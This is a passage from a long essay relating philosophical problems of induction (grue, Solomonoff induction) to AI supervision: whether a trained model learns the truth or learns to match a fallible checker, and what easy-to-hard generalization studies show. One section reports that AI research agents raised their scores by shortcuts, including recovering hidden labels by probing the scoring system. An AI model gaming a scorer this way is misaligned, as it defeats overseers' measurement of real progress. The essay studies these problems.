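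Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about learners that find the best-rewarded answers in any circumstances, for the case where the checker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A learner that reports the truth and one that matches the checker's judgments do equally well in training, so a training method that favours neither may produce the one that matches the checker. Real training methods have inductive biases, so they may favour one, and the theorem does not rule out a method that reliably produces the truth-reporting learner. But both learners get the same feedback, so something other than the feedback has to favour the truth-reporting one.

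The other theorem concerns a checker who makes mistakes in training that a learner can predict. Every learner that maximizes its reward then matches the checker, because telling the truth would reduce its reward. Suppose the engineer labels 10,000 snippets and always approves code whose only fault is a certain timing error, which occurs in 200 of them. The truth-reporting learner agrees with 98% of these labels and the checker-matching learner with 100%. The exponentially weighted rule would give the checker-matching learner about 99% of the weight on this record, so the truth-reporting learner fares better when the two have the same track record.

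### Rare switches and ordinary predicates

Schurz deals with grue by combining an assumption about language with his theorem about methods that switch between basic methods. He calls these switching methods Goodman-methods. Ten basic methods give about 1.2 trillion Goodman-methods that switch exactly three times in 1,000 rounds.

A forecaster can still compete with all of them, because regret bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of methods, and that logarithm is only about 28 here. If the number of rounds is known in advance, the bound is about 0.12 per round for 1,000 rounds and, still with three switches, about 0.014 for 100,000 rounds. Schurz's variant of the exponential rule, called fixed share, gives a similar guarantee. After every round it redistributes a small share of each basic method's weight over the whole pool, so a method that did badly for a long time can recover quickly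 once it starts to do well. The long-run guarantee covers only Goodman-methods whose switches become rare relative to the number of rounds.

The assumption is that the basic methods use qualitative predicates. Rudolf Carnap proposed in the 1940s that induction use only such predicates, whose meaning involves no particular time, place or object. This admits "green" and excludes "grue". Goodman replied that the distinction depends on which predicates one takes as basic. Let "bleen" mean blue if first observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" will define "green" as grue if first observed before the date and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" is the predicate that mentions a time.

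Sterkenburg calls Schurz's appeal to Carnap a weak response, since philosophers found Carnap's reply inadequate from the start. He adds that the straight rule extrapolates the frequencies of whatever events people have picked out, so the problem becomes whether they have picked out the right ones.

Schurz's theorem does not need the assumption when there is only a single switch. "Green" and "grue" are one switch apart in either language, so a forecaster who starts from either will do as well in the long run as the better of the two. The choice of language matters more when rivals switch often. A predicate that alternated between green and blue every day would seem constant to someone who had a word for it, and the theorem would not guarantee that an English speaker does as well as methods that used it.

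The checker-matching learner is a frequent switcher of this kind. Suppose the checker is wrong about a random fifth of questions. The checker-matching learner would then switch between agreeing and disagreeing with the truth-reporting learner in about 32% of rounds, so the number of switches would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Someone could add both learners to the pool as basic methods. Carnap's criterion would not rule out either one, because neither "correct" nor "acceptable to a competent engineer" refers to a particular time, place or object. But the pool would then contain two methods with equal records that disagree where nobody checks, as in the tax office, and no weighting based on the record could favor one over the other.

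### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution was to choose between predicates by how people have used them. A predicate is entrenched if people have often generalized from it. People have generalized from "green" many times and from "grue" almost never, so Goodman would choose "green".

This is a plausible account of human practice, but it does not explain why the practice should succeed. Sterkenburg suggests that meta-induction might help. Each regularity would count as a method in a pool, and people would be justified in favouring those that had been extended to new cases most successfully. He calls the idea fairly speculative and does not develop it.

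Before the date in its definition, "grue" has as many successes as "green". Similar predicates whose dates have already passed led to false predictions, but counting those failures against "grue" means grouping it with them because they all mention a date. Someone who started from "grue" and "bleen" would group them differently. So entrenchment can support our preference for "green" only once we have accepted our own way of classifying predicates.

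Even on those terms, entrenchment does not settle the choice between the two learners, because both predicates are entrenched, unlike "grue". People have extended claims about the truth to things nobody could see at the time. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846, about one degree from where they expected it. (Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had guided Galle, later inferred another planet from irregularities in the orbit of Mercury, but that planet does not exist.) People also have long experience of predicting what others will accept, as barristers, advertisers and examination candidates do.

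Entrenchment is also a fact about human habits. It gives people a reason to interpret a record in one way, but the learner's answers depend on its own bias, which may differ from those habits.

### Two small classes of functions

Statistical learning theory appears to offer a reason for preferring one inductive bias to another that does not depend on habits. If a learner considers only a small class of functions, a function in that class that fits the data is less likely to fit by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues use the function on the numbers from 0 to 18 to show that this reason is incomplete. The observations are again f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and all arithmetic is modulo 19.

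The straight lines ax + b form a class of 19² = 361 functions, since a and b can each take 19 values. The cubics form a class of 19⁴ = 130,321. The rival function f₂ multiplies out to the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, so it also belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which has 361 members too.

| Class | Members | Fit the first two observations | Fit all three | Value at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
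| Straight lines | 361 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x³ − 4x² + ax + b | 361 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| All cubics | 130,321 | 361 | 19 | any |

In each of the small classes, two observations rule out all but one function, and the third observation tests it. A function picked without regard to the data would have had a 1 in 19 chance of passing. Both small classes pass, so by this standard they have equal support.

Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built the second class from f₂, and one may object that nobody would have thought of it without seeing the data. But they ask why it feels tailored when the straight lines do not. We can remove the suspicion of tailoring by considering every class of this type. Fixing the coefficients of x³ and x² in all possible ways divides the cubics into 361 classes of 361 functions each. Of these classes, 19 pass the test, and their surviving functions give each of the 19 possible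 values at 0 once. Requiring a class to be small and to pass the test therefore leaves f(0) as open as before.

Low degree is a further preference, and it does not always work. It does badly with the function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest, although that function is also simple in an ordinary sense. Daniel Herrmann raised a related doubt in 2020 by proving a close variant of the theorem that computer scientists cite in favour of simple hypotheses. Interpreted in the same way, his theorem would support complex hypotheses.

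### Solomonoff induction from where one stands

Ray Solomonoff proposed a more general measure of simplicity in 1964. He used a Bayesian mixture like the one for probability forecasts in the prediction game, but the methods are computer programs. A program that is ℓ bits long gets an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. If losses are logarithms to base 2, the mixture's total loss on any sequence, however long, is at most ℓ bits more than that of any ℓ-bit program.

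In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) say that universal induction combines two old principles, Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and Ockham's preference for the simplest. They think it arguably solves the problem of formalizing ideal inductive inference. No computer can carry out this ideal, because some programs run forever without producing their next output and no general procedure identifies them all.

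Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, we can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, so some program predicts it perfectly, but the original predictor never gives the right digit a probability above one half.

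Ebtekar and colleagues keep the ideal but replace simplicity with accessibility. They adopt Schurz's point that people can ignore methods they could not have used. The accessibility of a piece of information depends on the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it, given everything one already has, which they call an information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is well over a hundred thousand characters long, but someone with a library can retrieve it with the words "text of Hamlet". In the same way, someone who has seen only f(4) = 4 can guess "copy the input" and predict the next two observations, while nobody could have singled out f₂ before seeing all three.

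Their Theorem 3 states what a forecaster gains by using all this information. Let q be the information at the vantage point, and let L(q) be the total loss of a Solomonoff mixture whose programs can consult q. Let p be the code of some rival predictor, and L(p, q) the loss of a mixture whose programs can consult both. The information that p adds about the data is

I = L(q) − L(p, q),

the number of bits of loss that access to p would save. A mixture that can consult p includes a short program that simply runs p, so L(p, q) is at most the rival's own loss plus a constant c. Therefore

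L(q) − Loss(rival) ≤ L(q) − L(p, q) + c = I + c.

Apart from the constant, the rival can beat the mixture only to the extent that its code contains information about the data beyond what was available at the vantage point.

Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. A rival whose code lists the results in advance has a loss of 0, while the mixture typically loses about 1,000 bits, and all of that difference is information in the rival's code. If the code instead contains a million random digits unrelated to the tosses, it is very long, but I is close to zero and so is the rival's possible advantage. Another theorem shows that no short program can reliably generate code with much additional information about the data, even with random numbers. So an engineer cannot reliably write a much better predictor without first learning something about the data.

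### Whether the choice of language returns

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) compares a "natural" universal computer with a "gruesome" one. On the natural computer, a string of zeros has a shorter program than a string of zeros followed by ones. On the gruesome computer, the order is reversed. Unless there is a principled reason to use the natural computer, a long run of zeros gives no reason to expect another zero.

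Defenders usually reply that the choice of computer matters less as data accumulate, because mixtures based on different computers converge on the same predictions. They answer the other complaint, that nobody can compute the mixture, by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they cannot rely on both replies, since the computable approximations do not always converge. Sterkenburg doubts that even the mixtures themselves always converge, because two of them can assign very different probabilities to a given sequence, and on some sequences their predictions never converge. He also questions what simplicity contributes, since the guarantee comes from giving every program some weight, and the same mixtures can be described without mentioning length.

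Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any set of initial weights can be presented as a preference for simplicity in some language. They answer that people need not look for the right language, because the information they have already includes every language they can use. If a different computer would be more suitable, a short instruction can specify it from the vantage point, so the mixture loses little by starting with another one.

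This is a good answer to someone who fears a large loss from picking the wrong language. For us, describing "grue" takes everything "green" does plus a date, and specifying one day out of a million takes about 20 bits. The mixture therefore gives "grue" about a millionth of the weight of "green". If emeralds observed after that date turn out to be blue, the mixture will lose about 20 bits more than a grue predictor and then do just as well. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would start with the opposite preference and face the same small penalty.

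The theorem cannot be used to determine which of the two people is right before the date arrives. Each reasons correctly from their own vantage point, and the theorem does not rank vantage points by how close they are to the truth. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude only that no realistic alternative will do substantially better. Like Schurz's conclusion, this is a claim about optimality, not reliability.

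### Whether truth is more accessible than the checker's verdict

An AI system's answers depend on its own inductive bias, so the relevant vantage point is the system's rather than its users'. Suppose a model has trained on a large body of human text, and people then use a checker's verdicts to train it to answer questions. If the model favours whatever is more accessible from what it has already learned, it might learn either to report the truth or to match the checker.

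There are good reasons to expect a learner to report the checker's verdict rather than the truth. Human text contains mistakes, so a model can predict it well only if it can predict the mistakes as well as the facts. Such a model can already predict in detail what an engineer or a doctor would say, and because those predictions are already in human language, a short instruction may be enough to retrieve them. The truth may take longer to specify, especially if the model represents the world in terms unlike ours, because its representations would then need translating into human language. Friedl and colleagues exclude this translation problem by assuming that the learner and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

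However, facts help predict many writers at once. A thousand accounts of an election will mostly agree about who won, while their mistakes will differ, so a model that represents the result once can use it to predict all of them. To predict a particular checker, the model may need the facts plus an account of which facts the checker can see and how the checker reasons about the rest. The checker's verdict would then take longer to describe than the facts.

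*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* collects findings that support this side. Models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found, without using labels, directions in a model's internal activity that separate true statements from false ones. A single direction takes very little information to specify by the standards of a large model. But researchers can only confirm that a direction tracks truth by testing it on statements whose truth they know, and on those statements it might equally track what informed people believe.

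Even if the truth is more accessible at first, a few predictable mistakes by the checker can reverse its advantage. Suppose the truth takes 10 fewer bits to describe, so that it starts with about 1,000 times the weight of the checker's verdict, and each learner gives a probability of 0.99 to its own answer. Whenever the checker makes a mistake that the checker-matching learner predicts, the truth-reporting learner loses about 6.6 bits more than the checker-matching learner. Two such mistakes among the training labels put the checker's verdict ahead by about ten to one. Random mistakes do less harm because neither learner can predict them.

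The accessibility argument therefore doesn't favor either side in general, because which target is more accessible depends on how a particular model represents the world and on how predictable its checker's mistakes are. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on verdicts from checkers of differing quality, with the quality indicated each time, so that people can later ask for the verdict of an ideal checker. Predictable mistakes then no longer count against the truth as a target, since the model can attribute them to the weaker checkers. But a model could still take "ideal checker" to mean the best human checker rather than one who is always right, and both readings fit all the verdicts it has seen.

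### Losses that nobody observes

What Theorem 3 guarantees also depends on what counts as data. The theorem bounds the loss on a sequence that the forecaster eventually observes, one item at a time. If the sequence consists of the checker's verdicts, the theorem guarantees good predictions of those verdicts, and we should expect a method that satisfies it to produce a checker-matching learner.

Suppose instead that the aim is to predict the truth, and that a mixture initially gives the checker-matching learner 1,000 times the weight of the truth-reporting one. Both learners are certain of their answers, and they disagree about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which the checker is wrong. The table gives the mixture's total loss with these initial weights and with the weights swapped.

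| Initial weights | Outcomes revealed after each question | Outcomes never revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 for the checker's verdict | 10 bits | about 10,000 bits |
| 1,000 to 1 for the truth | 0.0014 bits | 1.4 bits |

If people learn the outcomes, a bad initial preference adds 10 bits of loss only once, because the first outcome eliminates the checker-matching learner. If people never learn the outcomes, the same preference adds 10 bits on every question. The initial weights then account for almost the whole result, whereas the theorem can treat their effect as a small fixed loss when outcomes arrive.

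Accessibility can still be useful as a hypothesis about which learner a training method will produce. People can test that hypothesis on questions that the checker gets wrong but someone else can answer.

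## Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization

A learner shows easy-to-hard generalization if it does well on hard tasks after receiving supervision only on easy ones. Researchers study this with questions whose answers they know but hide from the learner. A typical experiment has four steps.

1. Sort a set of questions by difficulty.
2. Train a model on the easy questions and their correct answers.
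3. Give the model the hard questions without any answers.
4. Score its responses against the hidden answers, and compare them with those of a model that had no training examples and a model that trained on hard questions.

The hard questions stand in for tasks that people cannot check.

### The share of the supervision gap recovered

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measure success by the share of the supervision gap recovered, which is

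(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

Each term is a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, no questions, or hard questions. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard questions, and 58% after training on easy ones. Training on hard questions adds 10 points and training on easy ones adds 8, so training on easy questions recovers 80% of the gap.

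This share compares easy supervision with hard supervision, and a high value does not mean the model is usually right. Accuracies of 90%, 98% and 100% would also give a share of 80%, but the model with easy training would then be wrong on 2% of hard questions instead of 42%. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know its error rate. On one of Hase and colleagues' question sets, a mix of high-school and college science, ten solved examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%. When the gap is that small, chance differences of a point or two can also change the share greatly.

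### Easy examples and latent knowledge

Hase and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-70b, an open language model. In their simplest set-up, the model read eight or ten solved questions and answered a new one. They measured difficulty by school grade, expert rating, the cognitive skill required, the length of the question or answer, the number of reasoning steps, and how much trouble smaller models had with the question. The table gives the share recovered on hard questions for the main comparisons, with 95% margins.

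| Questions | Easy against hard | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school science | Grades 3–5 against grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Grade-school science | Lowest against highest expert rating | 98% ± 36 |
| Grade-school science | Simple against complex cognitive skills | 100% ± 20 |
| Science and mathematics | High school against college | 97% ± 59 |
| General-knowledge trivia | 1–2 facts to combine against 4–5 | 72% ± 93 |
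| Arithmetic word problems | 2–3 steps against 6–11 | 79% ± 60 |

Every estimate lies between 70% and 100%, which surprised the researchers, but several are very imprecise. The margin of error for trivia runs from below zero to well over 100%. Hase and colleagues call these results statistically significant, but their p-values for the college questions and the trivia are both about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is strongest for grade-school science.

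Ten school problems can hardly teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out knowledge the model already had from pre-training, and that examples of any difficulty do this about equally well. To test whether the examples only showed the model how to format its answers, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the whole explanation. If they are right about latent knowledge, the experiment mostly tests an inductive bias acquired in pre-training, and easy supervision can bring out only what the model learned then.

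The share may fall as the difficulty gap widens. On college questions, it was 97% with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Hase and colleagues say only that performance "may begin to decline", and their caution seems right because the source of the examples changed along with their difficulty. The high-school examples came from the same collection as the college questions, while the third- and eighth-grade examples came from another.

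They also compared training on easy and hard data when some of the labels were wrong. When the error rate was twice as high for hard labels as for easy ones, easy training gave better results on hard questions once at least 10% of the easy labels were wrong. Supervisors who can't judge hard tasks reliably may therefore do better to supervise easy tasks well.

### A verifier trained on easier problems

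Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, start from the observation that judging a solution is often easier than producing one. They took competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty and first trained two models on levels 1 to 3: a solver, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which scores them, step by step in most versions. They then used the verifier to supervise the solver on levels 4 and 5, for which neither model had seen human solutions.

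One way to use the verifier is weighted voting. The solver writes many solutions to a problem, the verifier scores each, and the answer with the highest total score wins. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. A majority vote would choose 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15 by 1.6 to 0.5. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting did better than majority voting, especially on the hard problems. Their larger model chose among 1,024 solutions to each problem and solved 52.5% of 500 test problems that covered all difficulty levels.

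They also used the verifier's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The table shows the accuracy of their smaller solver after training on two collections of solutions.

| Training of the solver | Levels 1–3, first collection | Levels 4–5, first collection | Levels 1–3, second collection | Levels 4–5, second collection |
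|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy solutions only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Plus practice on easy problems, scored by final answer | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Plus practice on all problems, with the verifier's scores | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Most of the improvement is on easy problems. About 260 of the 500 test problems are at levels 4 and 5, so in each collection the last row shows only two more hard problems solved than the row above it. With another training algorithm, the solver solved 10.7% of the hard problems after practice on all problems and 16.0% after practice on easy problems alone. The verifier was more useful for choosing among solutions than for teaching the solver to produce better ones.

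Sun and colleagues also ran a simpler version of the voting experiment on programming problems. A verifier trained only on introductory problems picked one of sixteen programs for each interview-level problem, which raised the share solved from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%.

In the mathematics experiments, Sun and colleagues used some answers to hard problems. They chose which version of each solver to keep by its accuracy on a validation set that included problems from all five difficulty levels. Nobody could select a solver this way for tasks that people cannot check.

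### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Later work disputes these results. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that earlier studies relied too much on what people find difficult. They measured difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six question sets, using a method that designers of school examinations use. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

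1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is 2 units higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is 2 units lower, 12%. The questions are then ordered by difficulty, using the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

This order was only weakly related to human measures of difficulty. The highest rank correlation was 0.56, with answer length in one set of mathematics problems. In the same set, the correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08, so problems with more steps were no harder for the models.

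Kordi and colleagues divided each question set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. The model usually improved most on groups next to the one it had trained on, and less as the gap in difficulty grew. Sometimes it did worse than it had without any training. In one set of questions on academic and professional subjects, training on the easiest group helped with neighbouring groups but helped little with the harder half.

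They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. If many of the questions that people call hard are easy for models, a model can do well on "hard" questions without generalizing across a large gap in difficulty. They also used ten difficulty levels, where others had used two or three, so they could test wider gaps.

However, the two studies did not test quite the same thing. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so even a few examples could bring out a lot of ability it already had. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, which had less to gain. On grade-school science, training on any of the ten groups made almost no difference to performance on the others, which may mean there was little left to improve.

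Easy-to-hard generalization also depends on the training method. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several methods on problems that require following a procedure, such as planning. Training on simpler problems helped with more complex ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best.

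Both kinds of difficulty matter to a user who cannot check hard tasks, because difficulty for humans determines which tasks people can supervise and difficulty for the learner affects where it will fail. The weak correlation between them could help the user, since a task that no human can judge might be easy for the learner. It could equally mean that some tasks people consider only slightly beyond their reach are much harder for the learner than anything in its track record.

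### Transfer to other forms and other domains

A new task can differ from the training tasks in ways other than difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* also tests whether models can apply a procedure when a problem is stated in a different form, or representation. Transfer between representations was close to zero or negative, although the same models could usually go from simple problems to complex ones within a single representation. A learner that has succeeded on increasingly difficult tasks without a failure may therefore still fail on a task that differs in some other way.

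Several studies examine transfer from verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer, to open-ended ones such as writing. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, whose reinforcement learning was mostly on reasoning problems, did very well at creative writing. It also cites work by Huan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance in a wide range of other areas, much more than supervised fine-tuning on mathematics did.

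*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the questions a model practises on from the source of its reward, which such studies often change together. The reward came from either an automatic check of the answer or a reward model, which scores responses by how good they seem. Gains in mathematics and programming hardly depended on the source of the reward. Practice on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics problems with an automatic check. Gains on open-ended tasks did require a reward model, and they grew as the practice requests became more open-ended. With an automatic check, these gains levelled off whatever the model practised on.

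This is evidence against the idea that verifiable training alone is enough for open-ended tasks, though only for fairly small models that answered in a single turn without extended reasoning. The evidence also depends on judges' scores of the open-ended responses, and a learner that matched the judges' taste would score well whether or not its responses were otherwise good.

### Automated research on weak supervision

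In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to try to improve supervision. A small model supervised a larger one, and nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train the larger model with that supervision. The agents could propose methods, run experiments and share results, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

The score was the performance gap recovered, which resembles the measure from Hase and colleagues but starts from the weak teacher's accuracy instead of the student's accuracy without supervision. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a student with correct labels 80%. The student has then recovered 15 of 20 points, or 0.75. But if the student was already right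 74% of the time without supervision, supervision added only 1 of the 6 points still available, and the measure from Hase and colleagues would give about 0.17. They chose the unsupervised starting point for this reason.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares agents with two human researchers on a set of questions about which of two chat responses is preferable. The humans spent a week tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer programs. The programming test included problems harder than any in training, so it partly tested easy-to-hard generalization. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programs.

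Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods on a full-size commercial model. It added half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did not draw out the model's judgements well enough, but also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

The agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and used it instead of the teacher's labels. On programming, some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others recovered hidden labels from the scoring system by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but none of them had foreseen these tricks.

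Some shortcuts also worked on the test questions that differed from the training data. This is a practical version of the problem with "check-right" answers, since a method can succeed on both easy and hard questions for reasons unrelated to what people want it to learn. The researchers could find the shortcuts because they could read the agents' code and knew what a legitimate method would look like.

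Wen and colleagues stress that their problem suited automation because success could be measured numerically. The agents improved their methods using scores that compared predictions with correct answers, which the agents could not see directly. Anthropic hopes that methods discovered this way could later be used to train agents to evaluate research that has no clear measure of success. That would require methods developed on tasks with known answers to work on tasks without them, and the experiment has no results on whether they do.

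### What the hidden answers leave out

In all these experiments, someone could score the hard tasks. Most of the tasks had known correct answers, and judges gave their opinions on the open-ended ones. The results therefore concern generalization to tasks that are harder or that differ in form or subject, but not to tasks that humans cannot check. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no human effort could produce reliable answers, such as unsolved scientific problems.

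The experiments can still rule out some bad generalizations. If a model trained on third-grade examples learned to answer like a third-grader, it should do badly on college questions. A model that does well has learned something better. But experts wrote the answer keys for the college questions, so the test cannot distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that predicts what an expert would say.

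Contamination is another limit. Hase and colleagues could not establish whether their test questions had been in the models' pre-training data, and Kordi and colleagues have the same difficulty. In the example where easy training raised accuracy from 50% to 58% and hard training raised it to 60%, the 8-point gain might come entirely from memorized answers that any set of examples prompts the model to recall. Easy training would then recover 80% of the gap without any generalization. Such recall would not help with a task that nobody has ever solved, because the model could not have seen the answer in pre-training.

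### The dispute over verifiable training

People also dispute whether developers can rely on generalization when training AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, for the view that reinforcement learning on an ever broader range of largely verifiable tasks will carry over to other domains, including tasks that people judge badly. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Patel suggested that the need for verification shows the models are not general, and Amodei replied that there is already plenty of generalization. The commentary mostly agrees with Amodei, adding that models often work well on tasks they weren't trained on, though less well than on their training tasks.

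Patel (2025) had been more sceptical a few months earlier, arguing in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models were close to learning as humans do, companies would not need to train them separately in skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet.

Language models can write well, although no program can verify good writing. This may not support Amodei's view, because training directly on similar tasks would explain it without any transfer from mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues hold that people judge writing reliably enough for developers to train models this way, using human feedback or the model's own criticism. The same method would not work where human judgement is systematically wrong.

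The experiments support part of each position. Reinforcement learning on mathematics has improved performance in other areas, so there is some transfer from verifiable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues do not deny all such transfer, and *Where and What to Reward?* supports their narrower claim, since the largest gains on open-ended tasks came from rewarding what seemed good. DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence for Amodei than it appears, because its reinforcement learning was mostly, but not entirely, on reasoning.

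None of these results concerns a task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A supporter of Amodei's view could reasonably argue that transfer to so many areas makes transfer to one more likely. This cross-induction, like the one from nineteen readable scripts to a twentieth, is only as strong as the premise that the new area resembles the old ones. That premise matters most in alignment research, where the lack of safe feedback loops leaves little chance to correct a mistaken prediction about transfer.

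### Validating a training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues describe a more deliberate way to rely on generalization. Developers choose a training proxy, a task that is easier to supervise than the one they care about (the true task). In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both require understanding what drives a model's behaviour, so skill at the proxy might carry over to the true task.

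But the agent learns from the existing tests, and these may not measure honesty. If a dishonest model can pass them, an agent could predict every result without learning to detect dishonesty. Developers therefore need a reason to think that an agent that succeeds on these proxy tests will also detect dishonesty, and Bowkis and colleagues identify two ways to get one.

The first is to understand generalization well enough to predict it. A detailed theory, backed by experiments, would let developers work out, without scoring the true task, which proxies lead to good performance on it. This would supply the independent support that a track record lacks, much as Newton's formula connected falling bodies with planets. No such theory exists yet. Researchers still disagree about how far training on easy questions helps with hard ones, even when they can look up the answers to both. Like any account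 of a learner, a theory could be tested only on tasks humans can check.

The other way is to become better at evaluating the true task. One proposal is to split a judgement that people make badly into smaller ones that they make well, for instance by having two AI systems debate an answer until they disagree on only a single point. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller judgements will still be difficult, and that existing methods do not include a way to combine uncertain answers that share assumptions. If such a method worked, it would be valuable even if it took a lot of time and effort. Developers could train on the easily evaluated proxy and use the more demanding evaluation on a random sample of true tasks. They could then measure the error rate and would not need a theory.

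### Stand-ins for uncheckable tasks

To test either approach, researchers need tasks that resemble uncheckable ones but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, and research completed after a model's training cutoff.

In an experiment with expert-only tasks, non-experts would supervise a learner and experts would score it. Suppose the non-experts are wrong on 20% of the questions in a way the learner can predict, and the experts are always right. A learner that matches its supervisors will score 80%, and one that reports the truth will score 100%. Ordinary easy-to-hard experiments never create this contrast because they give correct labels on easy tasks. This design directly tests whether training produces a learner that matches its supervisors even when they make systematic mistakes.

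Testing a learner on tasks that only experts can check leaves out the case where the experts are wrong too. A learner that has read medical textbooks can answer as a doctor would, even if its supervisors know no medicine. It would score 100% by repeating expert opinion, which is no help on questions that no expert can answer. Success on expert-only tasks shows that a learner can do better than its immediate supervisors, but its advantage may come from other people's knowledge.

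Finished research avoids much of this problem. If a model's training data end in January and researchers settle an open question in June, the model cannot have memorized the result, and predicting what experts believed in January may lead to the wrong answer. Researchers could give the model the notes, data and code from before the discovery and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Of the two stand-ins, this one is closer to a task that people cannot yet check.

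Even so, the questions that researchers settled in the following months were probably easier to settle than those that remain open, which is another case of selection by checkability. Earlier papers may have hinted at the result, and in fields where experiments are hard to repeat, the published conclusion may be wrong. There are also few projects to test recent models on, because the projects must have finished after the models' training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training data, which makes more projects available, but the results then describe those models rather than the stronger ones people want to rely on.

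| Kind of task | Supervisors make systematic mistakes | Model could have learned the answer from its data | Someone can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard benchmark questions | no, if they label only easy ones | yes | yes |
| Tasks that only experts can judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Research finished after the training data end | sometimes | no, apart from hints | yes |
| Tasks that nobody can check | often | no | no |

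Researchers could combine the two designs by having non-experts supervise a learner on finished research, using the established results as hidden answers. The learner's error rate on this research minus its error rate on ordinary tasks would be a reasonable first estimate of γ, the increase a user must allow for on uncheckable tasks. If errors rose from 2% to 12%, a user who could tolerate an increase of only 8 points would have good reason not to rely on the learner. If they rose only to 3%, the user would have better evidence for relying on it than any number of extra successes on ordinary tasks could provide, although that evidence would still come from problems that people had already solved.
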